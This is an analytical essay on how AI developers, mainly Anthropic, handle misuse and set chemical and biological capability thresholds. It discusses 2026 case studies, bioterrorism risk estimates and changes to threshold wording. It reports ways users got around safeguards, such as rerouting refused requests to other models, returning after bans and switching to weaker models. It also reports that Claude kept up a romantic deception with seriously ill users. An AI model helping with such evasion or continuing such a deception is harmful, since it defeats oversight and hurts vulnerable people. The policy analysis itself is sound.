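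A strict scam filter would also affect more people than a strict filter on dangerous pathogens. Nearly any message to a stranger could be part of a scam, so the scam filter would hinder salespeople, charities and people looking for a date. Relatively few people ask about dangerous pathogens. A developer that accepts a high error rate therefore has good reason to keep the blocked subject narrow. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and left many other potentially harmful subjects outside it.

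### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Some of the cases in Anthropic's September report are hard to classify. One customer, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic thinks the buyers were probably the Russian government and its defense industry. The customer asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists, which are routine procurement paperwork. One project was a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

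The evidence against this customer came from the account as a whole. In briefings that Claude helped to write, the customer told a director that the purchases were a way to evade European trade controls. A capability threshold wouldn't have helped, because any model that writes decent business emails can do this work, and no developer would treat that as a dangerous capability. Purchases for a CBRN weapon could look just as ordinary, so developers need to monitor accounts even when their main concern is what the model can do.

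Unauthorized copying of models is another case where the individual requests look harmless. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which is a normal technique when the developer has permission. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, says operators affiliated with Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026.

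Most of these requests concerned subjects such as software engineering, and none of them had to mention a weapon. But Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can give another model dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The copy doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and the effect is similar to a partial theft of the model's weights. A violation of the terms of service can therefore create a catastrophic risk even though no single answer was dangerous.

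### Guided weapons without a threshold

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group was also working on missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers. According to Anthropic, Claude took the place of human software engineers, and the group divided work among several copies of it running at once. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

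Long-range missiles can kill many people, but as conventional weapons they fall outside both Anthropic's weapons thresholds and California's rule on expert-level help. Anthropic dealt with the group as it would with scammers, by closing the accounts, sharing information with governments and companies, and improving its safeguards. By then, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

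There are good arguments for leaving missiles out. Armies built them for decades without AI, a missile program needs a lot of hardware, and a conventional warhead can't spread like a disease. The groups in Anthropic's four cases of weapons design also already had expertise and access to hardware, so they were not the novices that worry developers most in biology.

Even so, the separation is becoming less clear. Anthropic has developed tests of how well models can design conventional weapons and find military targets, and it reports that models are steadily improving on simulated tasks. A company that runs such tests is already judging the model as well as its users, and the results may eventually lead it to set a threshold.

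### Scientists whom no one accuses of planning harm

The biology cases are the hardest. Anthropic describes five in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

In the case that looked most worrying, a user wanted help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such research can improve vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with the application. Further investigation led to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic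 doesn't offer its services. The platform's developer later arranged for other models to handle the requests that Claude refused. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude ended up helping to edit some of the project's research papers and other outputs.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block work of this kind, so the scientist used only models from its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. A system that bases protections on each model's capabilities should work this way, with weaker protections on models that can help less.

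The classifier did not stop the remaining three projects:

- A researcher had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It proposed to study how a family of viruses defeats the immune system, with the stated aim of weakening a virus.
- Another used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venoms and design new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, though the same collection could help someone design a paralyzing agent.
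- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program, mostly for stated medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports.

In the work on venoms and toxins, the classifier behaved as Anthropic had designed it to. The scientists were not novices, and they were studying new compounds that might become medicines, not known weapons. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from a country outside its supported regions. The same research by a scientist in a supported country might have raised no objection.

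Outside experts were cautious about what the cases prove. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University. He pointed out that the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and that the US military also sponsors infectious disease research. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons program, he would want to know about the scientist's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence that the country has such a program. Scientists who hide their identity may have something to conceal, or they may just want the best tools for their careers.

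Anthropic concludes only that people associated with states that concern it are doing significant dual-use research and regularly get around its access controls. It doesn't argue that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Judging only the model falls short in these cases because a classifier can detect that a question concerns a dangerous subject, but it can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same thing. Anthropic concluded that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has reason to trust, which means checking who they are and where they work. For expert users, protection against a catastrophe therefore depends partly on judging people, much as a usage policy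 does, except that the check comes before they get access.

### The objection from present harms

Critics argue that focusing on possible catastrophes draws money, talent and political effort away from people whom AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, made this case in March 2023. They were responding to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In their view, the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their argument applies to any policy that puts rare future disasters ahead of common present harms, although they were not writing about thresholds for biological weapons.

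The cases from 2026 give the objection some force, because at least here the safeguards worked best against a harm that hadn't happened. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the mosquito-borne virus grant, although no one had been hurt. In the dating apps, some users told Claude's characters that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In some of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software from two units linked to Iran's security agencies.

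One reply is that concern about one kind of harm doesn't have to reduce concern about another. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about companies and governments, which have to divide limited budgets and staff.

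A stronger reply is that banks, police forces, app stores and social networks all work against fraud whether or not AI developers do, while far fewer institutions can stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the biology cases and publishing them. But Gounder reported that he also said these efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security. If developers neglected the problem, there might be no one else to take it on.

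The two efforts also share people and tools. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigated both the dating apps and the virologists, and the response to each includes closing accounts. Some of the money spent on one problem therefore helps with the other.

These replies justify separate, stricter rules for catastrophic risks. They don't show that developers have found the right balance between those risks and common misuse, and they don't excuse a model that keeps up a romantic deception with someone who says they are seriously ill. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its work on biology caused that failure, and fixing it wouldn't require weaker protection against pandemics.

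## The argument that AI could let non-experts cause mass harm

The separate rules for catastrophic risks rest largely on the argument that a capable enough model could let people without expert training kill on a scale that used to require a government or a large team of specialists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could let terrorists carry out attacks that only states could carry out before. Anthropic made a narrower version of the argument in its February 2026 risk report, saying that a model's help with chemical or biological weapons could go well beyond what the public internet offers and could raise novices to the level of experts.

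The argument needs five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of expertise stops many of them.
3. People with basic training far outnumber experts.
4. A model can supply the missing expertise.
5. Other barriers would not stop enough of the people who then tried.

If all five premises are true, a more capable model makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. Each is a matter of degree, so showing that one is only partly true weakens the argument without refuting it. But the argument needs all five, so if one is almost entirely false, the added risk is close to zero even if the other four are true.

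### Attacks so far

Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and few people have died when they did. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill with a biological agent, and all of them survived. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released a chemical agent on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and news organizations, and five people died.

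These are the best-known chemical and biological attacks by anyone other than a government, and together they killed fewer than 20 people. The Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people in the same year as the Tokyo attack. Governments have killed more people with chemical and biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research nonprofit GovAI, cites Rhodesia's program, which killed hundreds in the 1970s.

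Sceptics take this record as evidence that the weapons are hard to make and use, and that few people try. Supporters of the argument mostly agree, and they worry because AI might remove that difficulty. The low death tolls are a poor guide to the worst case, because none of the three attacks started an epidemic.

### Motive, expertise and numbers

Most people who attack civilians have aims that a pandemic wouldn't serve. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted an audience more than a high death toll. A disease that spreads would also kill their own supporters. Aum Shinrikyo, which did want mass death, is the usual counterexample, but it's hard to name many others.

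The risk can be worth worrying about even if almost nobody wants to cause mass harm, because one attacker could be enough to spread a contagious disease. Righetti's estimates assume that among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could build a dangerous virus, about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. Nobody can directly count the people who would attempt this, so the figure is a judgment based on past cases and comparisons with other fields.

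It's harder to show that a lack of expertise holds these people back. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. The 2001 letters fit this explanation, because the FBI's suspect was a scientist at a government biodefense laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo fits it less well, because the cult had scientifically trained members and spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. That effort killed 13 people in Tokyo, so it seems that a beginner with a chatbot would still be far from being able to cause mass harm.

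*Superintelligence Strategy* draws the opposite lesson from the same case and suggests that a similar group guided by AI could do far more damage. That is plausible if the cult mainly lacked good technical advice, but better advice would have helped less if its main problems were secrecy and bad management.

The size of each group is less controversial. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If a model enabled an extra 10% of the larger group to do something dangerous, two million more people could do it, or more than 13 for every laboratory biologist with a doctorate.

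Almost all of those two million would never hurt anyone. Righetti also assumes that, without AI, a capable person with only a bachelor's degree is a tenth as likely to try as a capable biologist with a doctorate. The number of capable people can therefore grow much faster than the number of attempts.

### What a model can add

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that, unlike a website, a model can pick out what is reliable from the internet's contradictory and misleading information, answer questions as problems come up and pass on know-how that is otherwise hard to find.

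*A Call for a Quantitative Report Card for AI Bioterrorism* argues that capability is better understood as the time and effort a task takes than as something a person either has or lacks. This answers an objection sceptics sometimes raise, that a patient terrorist could eventually get the knowledge AI provides from academic papers on Google Scholar. A person might learn as much from ten years of reading as from ten weeks of asking an AI questions, but far fewer people would finish the reading.

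There is good evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. The test's designers developed the questions with 57 expert virologists and made them hard to answer with a web search. Several models did better than most of the experts. In Anthropic's February results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 48%, compared with an expert average of 22%.

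Answering a multiple-choice question is a much smaller task than carrying out a project that lasts months, though. Anthropic acknowledges that strong test results are hard to translate into an estimate of how much a model would help a real attacker, because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be and has to test models on safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. In its planning trial, even the participants who had Claude's help wrote plans with critical failures.

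In 2024 sceptics argued mainly that the evidence was weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on whether language models help people find information and make plans, and whether specialized biological software helps them design something new. Hooker and colleagues found the existing studies immature, often speculative and limited in their methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their criticism of the methods still matters, but their verdict on the models is two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

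### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A first-time baker, for example, can follow a bread recipe exactly and still get a dense loaf. If making biological weapons requires a lot of tacit knowledge, a novice would fail even with perfect instructions from a model.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the classic case for this view in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of weapons programs. She argues that expertise belongs to teams as much as to individuals and is hard to transfer. Programs with money, materials and documents still struggled because they couldn't reproduce what experienced groups elsewhere knew how to do.

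SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that designs tests of AI models, challenged this reassurance in October 2026. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic hand skills in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure correctly and recognize common failures would take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions would take months to years, and learning to diagnose failures that nobody has documented would take years.

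They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that people overestimate the obstacles by treating expert judgment and basic laboratory skill as a single barrier. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

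These figures show that basic competence is widespread, but not that it is enough to make a weapon. The argument that it is enough depends on SecureBio's claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, which the sceptics doubt. Students also have teachers, working equipment and the freedom to ask for help. Someone working in secret lacks all three, although a model might be able to take the teacher's place.

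Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 that gives some support to SecureBio's view. Some participants had Claude and others had only the internet, and everyone did surprisingly well at basic biology tasks. But the trial had only eight participants and showed no sign that Claude helped.

That result complicates both sides' arguments. If novices can manage the laboratory work with the internet alone, tacit knowledge is a weaker defense than sceptics think, but a model also has less missing expertise to supply. Attacks must then be rare for some other reason, such as a lack of interest or the difficulty of a later step. The argument about AI is strongest if the obstacle is hard enough to stop most novices today but consists of problems that a good adviser could talk them through. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure might be such a problem. It takes a person years to learn, and the virology test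 is meant to measure a similar skill.

### Barriers that remain

An attacker who has the knowledge still needs materials, equipment, time and secrecy, and the weapon has to work. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed stressed that no single technical obstacle blocks every attempt. They often compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes but blocks most attempts.

Suppose there are four independent barriers and each stops 90% of the people who reach it, so that one person in 10,000 gets past them all. If a model weakens one barrier so that it stops only half, five in 10,000 get through. If it weakens two, the number rises to 25. The other barriers still stop most people, but they would cancel out the model's effect only if one of them stopped practically everyone.

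The need for physical materials is the most likely barrier, since a chatbot can't supply them. Anthropic thinks this barrier has weakened in biology because supplies have become cheaper and equipment more standardized. Governments and companies could strengthen it with better checks on who buys what. Righetti likewise finds that mitigations could lower the risk substantially.

### Four kinds of weapon

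How much a model's advice matters depends on what an attacker lacks. A perfect recipe is useless to someone who can't get flour.

| Weapon | Knowledge and practical skill | Materials and facilities | Can the harm spread on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | A major obstacle, especially expert judgment | A weaker obstacle than in the past | Yes, if the disease passes between people |
| Chemical | A major obstacle | An obstacle that grows with the size of the attack | No |
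| Radiological | Not the main obstacle | Access to radioactive material is the main obstacle | No; contamination can drift but doesn't multiply |
| Nuclear | A serious obstacle, but not the deciding one | Access to fissile material is the main obstacle, and producing it takes large industrial facilities | No; fallout can drift but doesn't multiply |

Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons that could start a pandemic, because an attack could be so damaging that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. The obstacles are also largely a lack of knowledge and skill, so an AI model could help someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. Anthropic adds that there may be no early warning, and that robust defenses are harder to build against a disease than against a cyberattack.

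Anthropic ranks chemical weapons lower because their harm doesn't multiply. Attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, and each one would give the authorities a chance to catch them. Anthropic still includes chemical weapons in its thresholds because knowledge can greatly speed up their development.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, like Anthropic, puts biological threats ahead of chemical ones. Its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites their cost-effectiveness, how easily an attacker could conceal them, their potential virulence and the disruption they could cause.

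Anthropic places nuclear weapons low on its list, although one could kill more people than any chemical attack in history, because it says access to materials limits nuclear and radiological threats more than knowledge does. In terms of the five premises, a model might supply missing expertise, but lack of materials would still stop nearly everyone. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it removed these weapons from its formal thresholds. The reasoning applies to individuals and small groups, but is less reassuring about a government that already has the material. Anthropic says it is working with the US Department of Energy to ensure it models nuclear risks properly.

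### From capable people to expected deaths

Righetti quantifies the argument about biology. The study covers attacks by "lone wolves," meaning one to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organization. Aum Shinrikyo was too large to qualify. The study defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

The model has six parameters:

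- how many people there are in each group, by level of training
- what share of them could build the virus in a laboratory
- whether the authorities would stop them
- how many of those who could do it would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

Righetti then compares the present with a future in which AI models have passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, the models enable an extra 10% of people with science bachelor's degrees to build a virus of a set complexity. In the second, they help produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The estimates assume that nobody adds safeguards in response.

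| Stage | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that a capable person with a science bachelor's degree tries in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Deaths if one happens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
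| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(The rows don't multiply exactly, because the results come from simulations that sample each uncertain number from a range.)

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try to cause one. The 12,000 additional deaths are a long-run average. Even with AI help, about 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic.

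These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. The low end of the second range equals the central estimate for the present. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) reviewed the study and made their own estimates. With the AI help, their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

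The reviewers' agreement gives some reason to think Righetti's numbers aren't eccentric. It is weaker evidence that they're right, because the reviewers were responding to the same model and there has never been an attack of this kind to check it against. The breakdown is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can say whether the estimate of capable people or the estimate of attempts is too high.

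### Whether experts are the greater danger

Another objection accepts that AI could contribute to a catastrophe but holds that developers should worry more about trained teams than about novices. A trained team can spot a model's mistakes, already has a laboratory and may need help with only one or two steps. A novice needs help with nearly every step and may not notice when the help is wrong.

The misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved scientists, not non-experts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber goes further than Anthropic, which did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

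Anthropic's assessments of its models give the objection more solid support. The company judged that Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, can significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says the company's August 2026 risk report reaches much the same conclusion about its models in general. Anthropic's test for novel weapons is now whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and it holds that its models can't yet do so.

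For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI because they could already succeed without it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August document, mostly rejects this assumption. He argues that making a difficult project much easier still matters, even if the group could have finished it anyway. Supporters of the argument make the same point about effort when they discuss novices and Google Scholar, and it is hard to see why it should apply to novices but not to well-resourced groups.

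The case for concentrating on novices is that AI has the most room to make a difference with them. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly for this reason, since they are among the least able to succeed today. In the study's inputs, laboratory biologists with doctorates account for about half of the expected attempts by capable people today, before excluding those whom the authorities would stop. With the AI help, the biologists' share falls to about a tenth, even though the number of them who could succeed doubles.

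Experts would be no less dangerous than before, but they would account for a smaller share of a larger risk. Righetti's model leaves out the best-funded experts. It covers people who acquire skills that others already have, but not skilled teams that use AI to create something worse than any existing weapon. Righetti suggests that the estimates might therefore be a lower bound on the total biological risk from models this capable.

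### Estimates for well-funded teams

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report breaks down that other risk. It concerns well-resourced teams that try to design biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Mowshowitz reports these estimates:

- Each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success.
- If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or it gets out by accident.

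Multiplying the highest figures gives a chance of 1 in 500 per decade for each potential attacker, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade is ten times as high, which implies about ten potential attackers.

Anthropic calls each step plausible but unlikely, and the whole sequence highly unlikely. Mowshowitz distrusts this kind of reasoning because any event looks improbable once someone divides it into enough unlikely steps. This sequence has only three steps, and Anthropic says there is credible evidence that secret weapons programs exist, which makes a 1% chance of an attempt look low. Mowshowitz also thinks the estimate for use is far too low, given the history of accidents.

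The steps also affect one another. A government that expects to succeed is more likely to try, so an AI model that improves the chance of success would probably also increase the number of attempts. Righetti's model allows for this by doubling the rate at which capable people with bachelor's degrees try once they have AI help. Anthropic could make a similar adjustment, but multiplying fixed ranges leaves out this connection.

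Anthropic's range is too wide to settle whether novices or experts are the greater danger, because the top is 400 times the bottom. As an illustration, if a novel weapon killed 100 million people, a probability of 1 in 50 per decade would mean an average of 200,000 deaths a year, far more than the 14,000 that Righetti estimates for lone attackers with AI help. A probability of 1 in 20,000 per decade would mean an average of 500 deaths a year.

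## How capability thresholds are worded and when they count as crossed

A capability threshold is usually a sentence or two of ordinary English, with no set test score at which it counts as crossed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have one for models that could help people without expert training use chemical or biological weapons. The wordings differ enough that the same model could cross one threshold and not another. Anthropic and OpenAI have each applied stronger protections to models without proof that the models had crossed a threshold, because the companies could no longer rule it out.

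### The wording for known weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI calls its comparable level High, and Google calls its version a critical capability level.

| | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
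|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science or engineering degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, and enough to enable them | Enough to add expected harm |
| To do what | Make or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Create known threats | Act out "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe |
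| With what result | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks | Harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | No baseline in the current text | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |

The companies' thresholds differ in whom a model must help. Anthropic's refers to people with a basic technical background, which includes an engineer who has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI's refers to novices with a background in a relevant subject, so a biology graduate qualifies and a civil engineer may not. The biology graduate needs less help, so OpenAI's threshold should be a little easier for a model to reach. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether a model has to help the engineer or whether helping the biology graduate is enough.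 Google's refers to resources and doesn't mention training, so it could include a skilled biologist living on savings and might exclude a rich amateur.

None of the three companies gives a number for how much help a model must provide to cross a threshold. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger protections, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

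OpenAI's test sounds stricter because the help has to enable novices to create a threat. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that it isn't clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Of the roughly 20 million people with technical degrees in Righetti's estimate, 0.01% is 2,000. Because the wording is unclear, experts who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about whether it counts as High.

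Google's threshold is based on expected harm, so a model that slightly raised the chance of an enormous disaster could cross it even if nearly every novice who used the model failed. Google gives no figure for "severe", so there is no fixed level of expected harm at which a model crosses the threshold.

Thresholds differ on whether a model must help someone deploy a weapon as well as make one. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy was inconsistent about this. Its summary table required help to create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, but an appendix counted help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. The current edition requires both. OpenAI's wording mentions only creating the threat. A model that could help someone make a weapon but not deploy it would therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and, on a strict reading, not Anthropic's.

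Anthropic's 2025 threshold set no minimum for how destructive the weapon had to be. The February 2026 rewrite added a clause about catastrophic damage, so a weapon that could hurt only a few people no longer counts. OpenAI lists the consequence in a separate column, as the risk that a model at this level creates.

OpenAI's threshold also covers chemical weapons, but indirectly. The company prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could be worse, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was very good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might stay below High.

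### Which year to compare with

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy compared what attackers could achieve with full access to a model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding, up to a year to work and no specialized expertise at the start. The current edition has no baseline in its threshold for known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

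OpenAI's 2021 baseline is only two years earlier, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between. A new model no more helpful than GPT-4 could therefore provide uplift over the tools of 2021 but none over the best models of 2023. Google's baseline is close to OpenAI's, since few people used generative AI in 2021.

Fixed baselines are also hard to reproduce, because nobody today can search the internet as it was in 2021 or 2023. Volunteers in a comparison group will find scientific papers published since then, and their search engine may give them AI-generated answers. Anthropic acknowledged that its comparison was hard to make in practice and said it had included the baseline to clarify what the threshold means. Testers still have to decide what the comparison group may use.

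### Radiological, nuclear and cyber harm

In 2025 Anthropic's main threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version of its policy, 3.4, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for radiological, nuclear or cyber harm, which the company handles separately. Google has one threshold for all four kinds of weapon and another for cyberattacks. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cyberattacks. It describes the nuclear and radiological abilities that would worry it, such as significantly speeding up access to a nuclear weapon without detection, but sets no levels for them.

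Anthropic's policy has never had a threshold for cyberattacks, a danger that Google and OpenAI both treat as central. The 2025 edition listed them among capabilities that needed investigation and might later require stronger safeguards. In his review *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic handling cyber risks entirely outside the policy, even if this works in practice.

### The higher tier for novel weapons

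Anthropic and OpenAI both have a higher tier, mainly for help to people who already have expertise. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI reserves Critical for new kinds of threat with no ready precedent, and uses High for abilities that significantly increase existing risks.

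Google has no such tier. Its second CBRN threshold, for less severe attacks, is below its main one.

Anthropic added its higher tier in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programs with moderate resources and expert teams. Its working definition was a model that could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

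In February 2026, Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The attackers' weapons had to be able to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

Since May 26, 2026, a model has needed to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise to cross Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic explains that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs could use the model to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists. There may be only hundreds of these specialists.

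The two tests can give different results. A navigation app significantly helps a taxi driver who already knows the city, because it warns of traffic jams. It functionally substitutes for the driver's knowledge only if a newcomer with the app can do the job as well as the experienced driver.

### Whether Anthropic moved the bar

Anthropic said it made the May change so that the threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had already meant. It believed that its earlier arguments that its models had not crossed the threshold would also hold under the new wording.

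That system card appeared on May 28, two days after the new wording took effect. Critics objected to both the change and its description as a "clarification". Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it is a revision, and that it weakens the policy because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. He doubts that a lack of world-leading specialists is the only barrier that matters. He suggests that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists, and that a model could be dangerous without being able to support a project from end to end.

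*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related problem. Anthropic ran only automated tests of Opus 4.8's chemical and biological abilities and skipped testing by experts, because the model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already judged below the higher tier. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the measures, and the threshold had changed since that judgment.

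Similar complaints came before the 2026 change. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion of the 2024 rewrite, called it unsettling that the company had substantially changed an earlier risk threshold.

Mowshowitz is right that a model must now give more help to cross the threshold, but he overlooks that the weapon can be less harmful. In February the weapon had to be far worse than COVID-19, but since May it has only had to be comparable. A model that could replace a specialist in work on a weapon as bad as COVID-19 would cross the threshold now but would not have in February. A model that halved the time an expert team needed for a much worse weapon, but couldn't replace any of the experts, could have crossed it in February but would not now.

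The second of these hypothetical models is closer to what Anthropic has reported about its real ones. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. It later judged, in almost the same words as the February test, that Claude Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also required harm far beyond that of COVID-19, but Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that it hadn't.

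There is no direct evidence that Anthropic changed the test to avoid crossing the threshold, and Mowshowitz's understanding is that Opus 4.8 doesn't fall between the old threshold and the new one. He asks the company to say so explicitly if a model ever does. Publishing a verdict under both wordings for the next few models would take Anthropic little effort and would address most of the accusation.

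### The "cannot rule out" rule

Once a company has a threshold, it needs a rule for models whose test results are unclear. Under the May 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below each threshold, and the policy set out what that required:

- Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways the model could contribute to an attack, and make a convincing case that it hadn't overlooked an important one.
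- Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- Testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would. They used versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might get around that training or steal the model.
- The company had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It thought there might be a long period when it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either.

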